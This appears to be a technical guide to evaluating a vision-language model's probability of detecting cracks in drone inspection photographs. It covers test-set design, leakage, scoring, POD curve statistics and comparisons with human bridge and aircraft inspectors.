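A VLM may have already trained on the test images, because developers train these models on huge web collections that can include public benchmarks. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) looked for benchmark images in such collections. Identical copies usually made up less than 3% of a benchmark, and near-identical ones up to 7%. If a model finds 80% of unfamiliar flaws and always gets the leaked ones right, 7% leakage raises its score only to about 81%. Leakage distorts the results much more if the leaked images include most of the borderline cracks,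 since those determine a90.

Checking for leakage is difficult even when the training images are available. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared the images in one medical benchmark with a large pretraining collection and found very close matches for 19.8% of them using one image encoder, but 4.2% using another. For a commercial VLM, the tester usually can't search the training data. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) avoids this problem by altering the test images and checking whether the model can still answer. The method reliably identified open models that the researchers had deliberately trained on test data.

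It is simpler to take new photographs and never publish them. *MMBench-Live* (2026) argues similarly for continually renewing benchmarks. Using a cloud service can also expose the photographs, because the tester has to send them to the supplier. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them or training on them.

Even a new photograph can contain marks that reveal where the flaw is. Inspectors often chalk an arrow beside a crack or lay a ruler next to it, so a model could score well by detecting these markers instead of the crack. Skin-cancer images have the same problem. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) maps the ink marks in one large collection, including some that lie on the lesion itself. The best remedy is to photograph the surface before anyone marks it. Where that's impossible, the tester can put similar marks and rulers on sound areas, then cover some of the cracks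 and check whether the model still reports them.

The tester should replace file names such as "crack_014.jpg" with random ones and remove the metadata that cameras store with each photograph. The camera and location can also reveal which images show flaws. If all the images of cracked parts come from a laboratory and all the images of undamaged parts come from a hangar, the model can separate them by recognising the laboratory, without detecting any cracks.

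Prompt tuning inflates scores less noticeably. If 20 prompts would each find 80% of cracks in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 87% on a test of 120 cracks by luck alone. Different prompts tend to miss the same cracks, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to be too high. The Department of Defense says that adjusting a system to improve its score on a test set is common practice and should stop. Testers should use separate photographs to choose the prompt, image size and settings, then keep those choices fixed for the test.

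If the interpretation is fully automatic, the handbook accepts a trial in which only the evaluator holds the answers. Otherwise, it recommends a double-blind trial, in which a third party holds them. A VLM might write "possible hairline mark near the seventh rivet", and someone must decide whether that counts as a hit. The tester should write the scoring rule before the trial, and the person who applies it shouldn't know where the cracks are.

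Finally, the photographs of undamaged surfaces must be as cluttered as those from real inspections. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* that common industrial benchmarks mostly use close-up images with controlled backgrounds. They collected their own images from 41 working robots at 2,239 inspection points, by day and night, with glare and obstructions. A test of aircraft skin needs dirt, shadows, scratches and paint lines, all of which can look like cracks. (Dark lines were the most common cause of false calls in the steel-bridge images.) If these features appear only in the photographs with cracks, a model can use them as another clue that a crack is present.

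### A sample plan

The plan below is for the drone photographs in the sample requirement. Each photograph of a crack shows only one crack, and each crack appears in only one photograph. The development portion is for choosing the prompt and settings, the sealed trial produces the score, and the reserve is for a later version of the model.

| Number of photographs | Development | Sealed trial | Sealed reserve |
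|---|---|---|---|
| **All cracked photographs** | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Crack in bare aluminium | 18 | 72 | 36 |
| Crack that has also split the paint | 12 | 48 | 24 |
| Each length band: 0.1–0.3, 0.3–0.5, 0.5–0.7, 0.7–0.9, 0.9–1.1 and 1.1–1.3 inches | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Even hangar light / strong glare | 15 / 15 | 60 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| Camera at 1 metre / 2 metres | 15 / 15 | 60 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| **Sound photographs chosen at random** | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
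| **Sound photographs chosen because they look cracked** | 40 | 200 | 200 |

The sealed trial has five cracks for every combination of length band, lighting and distance, three in bare aluminium and two with split paint, so that the long cracks are not concentrated in good light. Five cracks are too few to estimate detection for any one combination, so if an approver needs a separate a90/95 for glare, the trial would need at least 60 cracks in glare, and preferably 120.

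As many cracks as possible should have formed in service. The rest should be fatigue cracks grown in riveted, painted panels. Neither sealed portion should contain digitally inserted cracks. The photographs of sound panels should come from at least 20 aircraft and include some manufactured panels, so that the type of panel doesn't reveal whether it is cracked. The handbook's rule of thumb is to test at least three of anything that may vary, so three pilots should fly three drones in random order.

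The trial's 200 difficult photographs of sound items include 50 each with dirt, shadows, scratches and paint lines. False calls on these photographs need to be counted separately. Combining them with false calls on the random photographs would exaggerate the false-call rate in service, while leaving them out would hide what causes the model's mistakes.

An independent person should hold both sealed portions and release only the photographs, with random file names. Once the supplier or the operator's engineers have seen the trial's answers, that portion can be used only for development. The operator can then run one more test with the reserve, which has the handbook's minimum of 60 cracks. An operator whose supplier updates the model several times a year will soon need more cracks, or a contract that keeps the old version available.

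## Estimating probability of detection and false calls

At the end of the sealed trial, the tester has 1,320 drafted reports, 120 of them on photographs of cracked holes, and a list of the cracked rivet holes and the length of each crack. To get a90/95, the tester scores every draft, fits a curve to the scores and calculates how much better than the true value the result could be by chance.

### Scoring a written answer

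The methods in the Department of Defense handbook accept only a signal strength or a hit/miss result as data. Someone must first reduce an image or a paragraph of text to one of these. Each crack gets one result, so a draft that mentions the same crack three times still scores one hit.

The scoring rule should follow what happens to a draft in service. Under the sample requirement, reviewers open a photograph only if the draft reports a crack, and a hit must name the right rivet. A rule for that procedure could look like this:

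| Draft | If rivet 7 is cracked | If the photograph is sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Crack at rivet 7" | Hit | False call |
| "Possible hairline mark at rivet 7" | Hit | False call |
| "Crack at rivet 8" | Miss | False call |
| "Scratch at rivet 7, no action needed" | Miss | Correct clearance |
| "Cannot judge because of glare" | Miss, unless the trial includes the retake | Counted separately as a retake |

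The hedged report counts in full in both columns because it prompts the reviewer to check the photograph. The report of a scratch does not, even though the model flagged something in the right place. Some drafts will contain contradictions, such as clearing a panel and then recommending a closer look at it. The simplest remedy is to have the model fill in a list of cracked rivets and score only the list.

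The rule for counting hedged reports can change the result a good deal. Suppose the trial produces 84 hits, and 9 false calls on the 1,000 randomly chosen photographs showing no defect. If 14 of the hits and 5 of the false calls are hedged, excluding hedged reports leaves 70 hits and 4 false calls. Either rule could be reasonable, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the totals will be tempted to pick the one that lets the model pass.

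### From hits and misses to a90

Early studies estimated the detection rate for each band of flaw sizes by dividing the number of flaws found by the number present. This method needs many flaws. In the example below, the model finds 18 of the 20 cracks near 0.8 inch, or 90%, but with so few cracks the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above 72%. Wider bands would contain more cracks but mix easily detected cracks with harder ones.

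A fitted curve uses all 120 cracks at once. The usual model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1·log(a)

where *p* is the probability of detection (POD), *a* is the crack length and the logarithms are natural. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a hit, so a POD of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With lengths in inches, b0 sets the odds for a 1-inch crack, and b1 sets how steeply the curve rises.

Software fits the model by maximum likelihood. It tries different values of b0 and b1, and for each pair it computes *p* for every crack, then multiplies together *p* for each hit and 1 − *p* for each miss. The product is the probability of getting exactly these results, and the software keeps the pair that makes it largest. The example uses the midpoint of each length band as the length of every crack in it so that a reader can check the figures, but a real analysis would use each measured length.

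| Crack length | Hits out of 20 | POD on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 inch | 3 | 14% |
| 0.4 inch | 10 | 52% |
| 0.6 inch | 15 | 77% |
| 0.8 inch | 18 | 88% |
| 1.0 inch | 19 | 93% |
| 1.2 inch | 19 | 96% |

The best fit is b0 = 2.64 and b1 = 2.79. To find a90, the tester sets the odds to 9, whose logarithm is 2.197, and solves for the length. That gives log(a90) = (2.197 − 2.64)/2.79 = −0.159, so a90 is 0.85 inch.

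Using the logarithm of length is a convention, and some data fit better without it. In one of the handbook's examples, taking the logarithm raises a90/95 from 0.1974 to 0.2106 inch. The handbook also offers several other curve shapes, and warns against trying them all to get the smallest a90/95. A tester can use the development photographs to choose the curve shape and decide whether to take the logarithm, and then keep those choices.

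### Allowing for luck

The a90 estimate of 0.85 inch is below the sample requirement of 1 inch, but a90 is only a best estimate, and in about half of all trials it will be smaller than the true value. For a90/95, the tester needs the length at which the lower 95% confidence bound on the curve reaches 90%.

The fit also gives a standard error, *s*, for the log-odds at each length. In the example, s² = 0.189 + 0.349x + 0.250x², where x = log(a). The tester subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the curve, which leaves a 5% chance of being too optimistic, and finds the length where the result equals 2.197. At 1.14 inches, the curve is at 3.00 and *s* is 0.49, so the lower bound is 3.00 − 0.80 = 2.20. The a90/95 is therefore 1.14 inches, and the model fails.

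This shortcut is called the Wald method. Xia and colleagues consider it usually adequate for trials with 60 or more flaws if the important sizes are well covered. The handbook recommends bounds based on the likelihood itself over the Wald method because they come closer to the stated confidence. In this example, those bounds give about 1.11 inches, which also fails.

The operator could run a larger trial. If the hit rate in each band stayed the same, a trial with 240 cracks would lower a90/95 to 1.03 inches, and getting it below 1 inch would take about 320. The operator could instead accept 1.14 inches and inspect more often. Under the crack-growth rule used to set the requirement, the longest interval between inspections would fall from 5,000 flight hours to about 4,500. For many fleets, that would cost less than finding another 200 cracks.

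The 95% in a90/95 is how often the method should produce a bound at least as large as the true a90. Statistical Engineering's *How Well do POD models work* simulates 100 trials of an inspection whose true a90 is known, and the method does so in 95 of them. In the other five, the approver would have accepted a figure that was too small. The calculation also accounts only for sampling variation among cracks like those in the test, so it doesn't allow for cracks in service being dirtier.

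False calls need a similar allowance. Nine on 1,000 random sound photographs is 0.9%, but the upper bound is the figure to compare with a limit. Here it is about 1.6%, the rate at which nine or fewer false calls would happen only 5% of the time, so the model meets the 2% limit. Even for zero false calls in 150 opportunities, the handbook gives an upper bound of 2.0%, with an even-odds estimate of 0.5%. It recommends the even-odds figure for calculating risk to components, and an operator could also use that figure to plan reviewers' hours.

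### Trading misses against false calls

Many instruments return a number, such as a voltage, that engineers can analyse directly. *Assessing reliability of NDE flaw detection* (Koshti, 2019) simulates signals with the model â = 10a + 5 + δ, where â ("a-hat") is the signal, *a* is the flaw size and δ is normally distributed random noise, typically with a standard deviation of 4. Material without flaws gives an average signal of 5. The inspector reports a flaw whenever the signal exceeds a threshold.

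With the threshold at 15, a90 is 1.51 and 0.6% of sound sites produce a false call. Lowering the threshold to 11 improves a90 to 1.11 but raises false calls to 6.7%. Both figures depend only on the threshold, one straight line and one measure of noise, so the engineer can calculate the effect of any threshold from a single trial.

A VLM's stated confidence can serve as the signal in this kind of analysis only if it meets the handbook's four conditions. The signal must follow a straight line when plotted against flaw size (after taking logarithms, if that helps), its scatter must be about the same at every size, and its errors must be independent and normally distributed. If any condition fails, the software may still draw a curve, but the curve will be wrong.

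Nearly all of these are a problem for a stated confidence. It can't go above 100%, so the line flattens and the scatter shrinks for large cracks. Models also tend to write round numbers such as 90 and 95, which don't follow a normal distribution. The number may not measure the crack at all, since a model can be equally confident that a clean panel is clean. Analysts can treat a signal at its ceiling as "at least this large", but if most cracks score 95%, there is little signal left to analyse.

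The probability the model assigns to the token "cracked" is a better candidate if the supplier makes it available, because its log-odds have no upper limit. The tester should plot the log-odds against crack length before relying on them. If the plot isn't straight, the tester can still use a threshold to convert the values into hits and misses, as Kompanets and colleagues explain for crack detectors in general.

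Without such a number, the operator has cruder controls. One is whether to count hedged reports. In the example, counting them is worthwhile because it adds 14 hits and only 5 false calls, and the total of 9 false calls is still within the 12 that the requirement allows. The operator can also change the prompt. "Report any mark that might be a crack" should produce more hits and more false calls than "report only clear cracks". But a new prompt may also change which cracks the model finds, so each prompt needs its own curve.

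A third control is to run the model five times on each photograph and report a crack if any run does. A crack that the model detects in 30% of runs would then be reported 83% of the time. If each run independently makes false calls on 2% of sound photographs, the combined rule makes them on almost 10%. An operator who wants to use this rule should test it as a whole, with one combined answer per photograph.

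### The 29-out-of-29 rule

Some approvers test only one flaw size instead of estimating a curve. They show the inspector 29 flaws of that size mixed with sound specimens, and the inspector must find all 29 to pass. Twenty-nine is the smallest number of flaws that keeps the chance of passing below 5% for an inspector whose true POD is 90% or lower. At a POD of exactly 90%, the chance of finding all 29 is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, and it is smaller at lower PODs. With 28 flaws, the chance at 90% would be 5.2%.

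The rule is easy to explain and hard to dispute, but good inspectors often fail it. An inspector with a true POD of 95% passes only 23% of the time, and one with 99% passes 75% of the time. The model in the worked example finds 93% of 1-inch cracks according to its curve, and would pass at that size about once in seven attempts. An approver can allow one miss by using 46 flaws.

A pass also gives little information about flaws of other sizes. It doesn't locate a90, which might be far smaller than the size tested, and it extends to larger flaws only on the assumption that they are easier to find. False calls need a separate test, since a model that reports a crack in every photograph scores 29 out of 29. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. A VLM might complete ten attempts in an afternoon, and if each attempt uses new cracks, a model with a POD of exactly 90% has a 38% chance of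 passing at least once.

The rule also requires all 29 flaws to have the same POD. Flaws of different sizes don't meet this condition, and flaws of equal length may not either if half of them are in glare.

### What NASA found in its old flaw sizes

NASA relied for decades on figures from a trial that did not meet this condition. Its engineers design most crewed spacecraft using a table of standard flaw sizes, one for each common inspection method. They assume that a part has a flaw of the listed size in the worst place, and check that it won't grow until the part fails. 95% of inspectors were supposed to be able to find flaws of these sizes with 90% POD at 95% confidence. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, traced the sizes to the early Space Shuttle programme and found that most did not meet that standard.

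The main source was a pioneering 1973 study by C. R. Bishop, in which five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium panels. It included only a few cracks of any one size, so Bishop sorted the cracks by size, looked for the largest run of consecutive cracks that passed a test like the 29-out-of-29 rule, and took the smallest crack in that run as the inspector's limit. For one eddy current inspector, the run included cracks from 0.017 to 0.178 inch deep.

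Suppose an inspector examines 61 cracks and finds all 56 of the large ones but only three of the five small ones. With two misses in 61, the run passes at 90% POD and 95% confidence. The size of the smallest crack then becomes the official detection limit, although the inspector found only 60% of the cracks near that size.

Parker and colleagues reanalysed the same results by fitting a curve for each inspector. For X-ray inspection, the flaw size that 95% of inspectors should be able to detect rose from 70% of the metal's thickness to 83%. The original sizes for the other methods were generally too small as well. Penetrant inspection, which uses a fluorescent dye, was an exception only because a square-root error in 1973 had made its figure larger.

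The specimens had problems that no reanalysis could fix. Every specimen had flaws, so nobody could estimate the false-call rate. Many cracks were also visible to the eye after the makers etched the panels with chemicals. This may have made the X-ray and eddy current results better than they would be on ordinary parts.

Parker and colleagues know of no failure caused by the old sizes. This is reassuring about the spacecraft, but it isn't good evidence that the sizes are right. A wrong size can go unnoticed for fifty years because a part fails only if it has a missed crack, in a bad place, that grows as fast as the designers feared.

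NASA was able to correct the analysis because Bishop's report had printed the complete data. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the data. An operator testing a VLM should likewise keep every photograph, prompt and answer, not just the final a90/95.

The new method requires at least ten inspectors, each with a separate curve, and sets the standard size so that 90% of inspectors should reach it. It also includes a recommended false-call limit of 1% per inspector, at 50% confidence, and a proposed test of 60 sound sites with no false calls. But according to the handbook's table, that result supports a limit of 1.15%, and a 1% limit would require 69 sites. The 2023 paper described the requirement as expected in the next edition of NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components*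 (2023), which came out that August.

### Ten answers about one crack

Extra runs of a VLM cost almost nothing, so a supplier with 60 test cracks may run the model ten times on each and present 600 results. Runs on the same crack share causes of error, so the extra results add little information.

Repeated answers about the same flaw add little information when they are strongly correlated. A standard formula gives the effective sample size as roughly nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of flaws, *m* is the number of answers about each flaw, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same flaw after allowing for its size.

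| Correlation between answers | Effective number of flaws, from 60 flaws and ten runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 214 |
| 0.5 | 109 |
| 0.8 | 73 |
| 1 | 60 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even a million runs would provide only as much information as one run on each of 75 flaws. A tester who treats all 600 results as independent would calculate a margin of error almost three times too small.

Xia and colleagues show how to analyse repeated readings properly. Five inspectors each read the images of 105 simulated weld cracks twice, about a week apart and in a new random order, giving 1,050 readings. The model supposes that every reading has a threshold, the depth of crack that the inspector would only just detect on that occasion. The inspector scores a hit if the real crack is at least that deep. The threshold is a sum of five parts:

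threshold = average + crack + inspector + crack–inspector pairing + repeat

The average threshold was 33.41 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Each of the other parts varies around zero with its own standard deviation, which the study estimates from the hits and misses.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Between cracks | 14.85 microns | 91% |
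| Between inspectors | 4.12 microns | 7% |
| Particular pairings of crack and inspector | 0.78 microns | Under 1% |
| Between repeats | 2.09 microns | 2% |

Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(14.85² + 4.12² + 0.78² + 2.09²), or 15.57 microns. For a random crack and a random inspector, POD reaches 90% at 1.28 standard deviations above the average threshold. From these estimates, a90 is about 33.4 + 1.28 × 15.57, or 53 microns.

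Most of the variation came from differences between the cracks. Two cracks of the same depth can look quite different if one is tightly closed or lies under a thicker part of the weld. Repeat readings by the same person were so alike that their hits and misses would have a correlation of about 0.88 at depths where inspectors find half the cracks. If a VLM's runs were equally alike, ten runs on each of 60 cracks would give about as much information as one run on each of 67 cracks.

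The differences between inspectors are much less certain. Two of the five were inexperienced, and the 95% interval for the spread between inspectors runs from 1.64 to 16.05 microns. Five people are too few to show how much inspectors vary, which supports NASA's minimum of ten. In an earlier round, inspectors missed far more cracks when they could adjust the display's contrast, so Xia and colleagues fixed the settings and repeated the readings. Image size and cropping could affect a VLM's results as much.

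The same model could be adapted to a VLM trial. This is a proposal, since the study tested only people.

| In the X-ray study | In a VLM trial |
|---|---|
| Crack | Crack |
| Inspector | A combination of model and prompt |
| Pairing of crack and inspector | A crack that one combination handles unusually badly |
| Second reading | Another run with the same photograph and prompt |

Running three prompts four times each on 120 cracks would give the tester 1,440 answers and show whether the misses came mainly from the cracks, the wording or chance. The sample size would still be 120 cracks, not 1,440. Three prompts would also give only a rough idea of how much results vary between prompts, just as five inspectors gave only a rough idea of how much results vary between inspectors.

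The adaptation makes most sense where the prompt varies, for example if technicians type their own questions. Under the sample requirement, the operator uses one frozen version, so the approver needs the curve for that version, not an average over several. Xia and colleagues calculate the equivalent curve for individual inspectors. If the procedure in service runs the model once, the official score should come from the first run, and the other runs should be used only to measure consistency. If the trial includes a second photograph of each crack, taken from another angle, the statistical model needs another term for differences between photographs.

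### Damage that doesn't fit a curve

A probability of detection (POD) curve plots detection against flaw size, so it requires a measure of size. According to the handbook, two flaws with the same measurement should produce the same response from the inspection system, which rules out corrosion unless someone finds a measure that meets this requirement. A missing bolt has no useful size. A leak's flow rate matters for safety, but a photograph shows only the stain, which can be large even when the leak is slow.

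For such damage, the tester can report sensitivity by class, which is the share of missing bolts, leaks and so on that the model finds. The same allowance for luck applies, so if the model finds 58 of 60 missing bolts (97%), the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 90%. The 29-out-of-29 rule also suits this case fairly well because there are no sizes to mix, although the bolts must still be photographed from realistic distances. Each class needs its own test because a model that finds every missing bolt could miss most leaks, and a combined figure would depend mainly on how many of each the tester included.

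No trial can estimate a VLM's sensitivity to problems that nobody thought of. The model may well report something unexpected, such as a bird's nest in an engine intake. A tester can include a few surprises to see whether the model mentions them, but the result applies only to those surprises. An approver should welcome unexpected finds but not rely on the model to make them.

Machine-learning papers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-call rate as the threshold changes. Plotting the curve doesn't require flaw sizes, and it can help an engineer choose a threshold. A VLM that gives only yes-or-no answers produces one point on the curve per prompt.

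The Department of Defense recommends against ROC curves for inspection because they ignore the prevalence and size of flaws. The objection about prevalence is weaker, since a POD curve doesn't include prevalence either, and anyone can account for it afterwards. Size is harder to account for afterwards, and the same model gets a better ROC curve on a test with many long cracks than on one with many short cracks.

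### Large flaws and hard cases

The ordinary curve rises towards 100%. In the worked example, it predicts that the model will miss only one in 300 cracks that are 3 inches long. But the trial contained no crack longer than 1.3 inches, so this prediction extrapolates beyond the data. Statistical Engineering warns that the standard software can't correctly represent random misses unrelated to size.

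VLMs could easily miss flaws for reasons unrelated to flaw size. A reply might be cut off before it reaches the last rivet, or the model might describe the wrong panel. If this happened in 12% of photographs, POD could never exceed 88% and there would be no a90, yet the software might still report one. Analysts can add a ceiling to the curve as a third parameter and keep it if the fit improves significantly. Chance hits on tiny flaws can cause the opposite problem. In one case in the handbook, they flattened the fitted curves so much that some inspectors' a90 came out at over an inch, although those inspectors had missed none of the 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inch.

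The sample plan leaves out longer cracks, but they are worth testing separately because missing one could be disastrous. If the model finds all 59 long cracks in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cracks. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 long cracks, again with no misses.

An average can also hide a group of cracks that the model detects much less reliably. In a real example from the handbook, engineers pooled inspections of four different engine disks and got an a90/95 of 0.132 inch. The four separate curves were so far apart that hardly any of them lay within the pooled curve's confidence bounds. Allowing for the differences between disks left the average curve unchanged, with an a90 of 0.060 inch, but raised a90/95 to 0.788 inch. The larger figure is the better guide to what the results from a fifth disk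 might be. For the drone photographs, the tester should at least plot separate curves for glare and even light before relying on a combined one.

Even for cracks of one size inspected under one set of conditions, "90% POD" can mean two things. Each crack might have a 90% chance of detection, or nine cracks in ten might be found every time and the tenth never. The weld study's results are much closer to the second case. Its estimates imply that at 53 microns, where the average POD is 90%, about 84% of crack-inspector pairs would result in detection at least 99 times in 100, while about 5% would result in detection less than once in 100.

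Quantile POD deals with this by setting a standard for the hard cases. It gives, for example, the size at which 95% of the pairings have a POD of at least 90%. Xia and colleagues suggest extending their model this way where safety is at stake. With their estimates, that size is about 61 microns, compared with 53 for the ordinary a90, before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

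## Comparing the model with human inspectors

The model in the worked example had an a90/95 of 1.14 inches and failed a requirement of 1 inch. Its supplier could fairly ask whether the inspectors the model would replace do any better. In trials with known cracks, trained inspectors miss many visible cracks, and detection rates differ widely between inspectors and tasks.

### What inspectors find on a steel bridge

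The most detailed evidence on bridge cracks comes from Purdue University's *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a frame that imitated a two-span highway bridge, with girders about 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the ground, and hung short pieces of girder and plate from it, some cracked and some sound. A wooden deck blocked the light as a concrete one would, and wooden braces got in the inspectors' way. Thirty working inspectors took part: 16 from state transport departments, 12 from private firms and two from federal agencies.

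In the main task, the inspectors rode a lift to within reach of 147 painted specimens (counting each face of a girder piece separately). The specimens contained 70 cracks between 0.5 and 5.4 inches (13 to 137 mm) long. On average, the inspectors took just over four hours and found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst 22. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of them 3.25 inches long.

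The inspectors also made many false calls, from 14 to 268 each, with an average of 90. Based on the average numbers of cracks found and false calls, only about one report in three was right. This slightly overstates the inspectors' errors because the false calls include "possible cracks" that an inspector wanted to test further, but each of those would cost money to check. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks.

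Two other tasks went so badly that Campbell and colleagues dropped them after 11 inspectors. The first was inspection from the ground, for which seven of the 11 used binoculars. The average detection rate was 4%, partly because the bottom flanges hid some cracks completely. One inspector found five cracks this way, but spent over an hour and made 22 false calls. The second task was a close inspection of weathering steel, which forms a layer of rust and needs no paint. The average detection rate was 11%, and six of the 11 inspectors found nothing. The rate may be higher on a real bridge, where traffic moves a crack and keeps its surfaces fresh. The test specimens did not move, and rust slowly covered their cracks. Inspectors used a flashlight for 20 of their 21 detections on this steel.

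For the painted specimens, the fitted POD curve has an a50 (the crack length detected half the time) of 1 inch and an a90 of 5.5 inches. The inspectors varied too much for the software to give an a90/95. Three of them were no better at finding long cracks than short ones. Excluding them lowers a90 to 4.5 inches, but that figure would be hard to defend for a workforce that still includes such inspectors.

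The mix of cracks also affects the curve. Of the 24 cracks shorter than 1.5 inches, 17 were at rivet holes, while none of the 34 cracks longer than 2.5 inches were. Inspectors found rivet-hole cracks about 16 percentage points more often than other types of the same length, and the team had cut them with an electrically charged wire instead of growing them by fatigue. Of the 30 inspectors, 23 found even the smallest rivet-hole crack, which was half an inch long. Inspectors would probably do worse on short fatigue cracks at welds than the curve suggests.

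An older study by the US Federal Highway Administration supports the same conclusion. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) describes trials with 49 state inspectors on seven bridges. In one task, 44 of them examined part of a bridge closely from a lift. Together they made more than 300 inspections of details with small weld cracks and correctly reported a crack 12 times, with 37 inspectors reporting none.

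### How far inspectors disagree

The Purdue inspectors' results differed sharply even on consecutive days, when the specimens had hardly changed. Experience doesn't explain the differences, since detection fell very slightly with each year in the job. An operator that tests a model against two or three inspectors could therefore get very different results depending on which inspectors took part.

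Inspectors' judgements of severity also vary. American bridge inspectors rate the deck, the superstructure and the substructure from 0 to 9. When the FHWA had its inspectors rate the same bridges, each part received between four and five different ratings on average, and one part received six different ratings. The agency predicts that 95% of ratings will fall within two points of the average, or between 4 and 8 if the average is 6. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good parts too low and poor parts too high. A single inspector's rating is therefore a weak standard for judging a model's rating.

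Agreement on a total can hide disagreement about the details. Twenty-two teams surveyed a concrete deck for delamination, where layers of concrete have separated, mostly by dragging a chain across it and listening. The true figure was about 19% of the deck. The teams' average was 13%, which is not far off, but only five teams came within five percentage points of the truth. Put together, the areas they marked on their plans covered 69% of the deck. (They had to draw on unlined paper and couldn't mark the concrete, which cannot have helped.)

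Aircraft inspectors vary too. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes tests at Sandia National Laboratories in which 12 inspectors from four airlines each spent two days examining a retired Boeing 737 and a row of panels. The panels imitated a fuselage joint and had 117 cracks growing from under the rivet heads. On the panels, a90 ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inch for 11 of the inspectors and was 0.91 inch for the twelfth. False calls ranged from 2 to 40 on 382 sound sites. Two inspectors with a90 values of 0.18 and 0.19 inch made 2 and 40 false calls respectively, so they would look almost equal if compared on a90 alone.

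The twelfth inspector found 34 of the 64 known flaws on the aircraft itself, which tied for the highest total. The lowest was 10. The FAA suggests that the cracks in the panels didn't look the way this inspector expected a crack to look. Skill at one task was a poor guide to skill at the other, and the same could easily be true of a model.

Crack length was also a much weaker predictor of detection on the aircraft, where the flaws were in many different places. The fitted a50 was 4.5 inches, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 72 inches, compared with an interval of 0.12 to 0.14 inch for the panels. The FAA concluded that a POD curve is meaningful only for a specific task under specific conditions. It also warned against treating the low scores as evidence of a safety problem, because many of the cracks were smaller than those airlines rely on finding.

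The pooled a90 from Purdue is 15 to 34 times the a90 of the 11 better inspectors on the Sandia panels. Both a90 values come from experienced people using their eyes and a flashlight. A supplier can make almost any model look better than "human performance" by choosing which value to quote.

### Where the misses happen

An inspector has to notice a mark and then decide whether it is a crack. Researchers at Sandia used video of the panel inspections to separate these two steps. They counted an inspector as noticing something when the inspector paused at a rivet and moved the light or their head for another view. The 11 inspectors with usable video each noticed 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. Most then made the right decision, and three never dismissed a crack they had stopped to examine. The main exception was the inspector with the 0.91-inch a90, who dismissed more than half of the cracks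 they had noticed.

A large flaw can draw attention away from a smaller one. All 12 inspectors found a 4.5-inch crack that had broken a frame in two, but only three reported a clearly visible 0.7-inch crack about five inches above it. At least one inspector had stopped on purpose, remarking that mechanics would have to splice the whole frame anyway. This complicates scoring in any comparison with a model, because a model that lists every crack would beat an inspector who reports enough to get the right repair.

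Expectations can have a similar effect. One inspector, convinced by past experience that there must be a crack in a particular spot, fetched a magnifying glass to look for it and missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches away. On balance, though, knowing an aircraft's usual trouble spots helped. Drawings of those spots helped less than they should have. Seven of the 12 inspectors missed a bulkhead crack, partly hidden by other structure, in exactly the place shown in their instructions.

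In the FHWA's weld task, inspectors took between 6 and 115 minutes, and about 40% of them gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. The inspectors estimated that they had been 0.63 metres on average from the welds they inspected, but observers estimated about 1.2 metres.

Automation is most likely to help here because software can process every photograph of every weld. It can't help with a weld that the drone never photographed, and a model may process a whole photograph and still fail to report the crack in it.

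### Long watches, rare flaws and little feedback

People also miss more signals as a long watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement that psychologists have studied since the Second World War. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double step, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance levelled off.

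How much of the decrement carries over to inspection is less clear. An inspector can look at a crack again, whereas a double step on Mackworth's clock was gone in a second. Inspectors also move about, change tasks and set their own pace. Neither the Purdue nor the Sandia trial was designed to measure the decrement. At Purdue, the chance of finding a crack was about 0.06 percentage points higher for each extra minute an inspector took. That figure compares slower inspectors with faster ones, so it doesn't rule out a decline within each person's four hours. The clock experiment seems more relevant to inspectors watching images pass on a screen than to those working from a lift.

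The evidence on rare flaws is stronger. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

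Professionals at work also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

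No one appears to have run an equally good experiment on bridges or aircraft, but some evidence hints at a similar effect. At Sandia, the first six inspectors began with a long panel that had few cracks, and worked slowly because they weren't sure what they were looking for. They sped up after seeing their first large crack on the other panels, and the researchers reversed the order for everyone else. The Purdue course had nearly one crack for every two specimens, far more than an inspector would meet in service. If the effect is close to as large as in breast screening, inspectors on a real bridge miss more than the 35% of cracks missed at Purdue.

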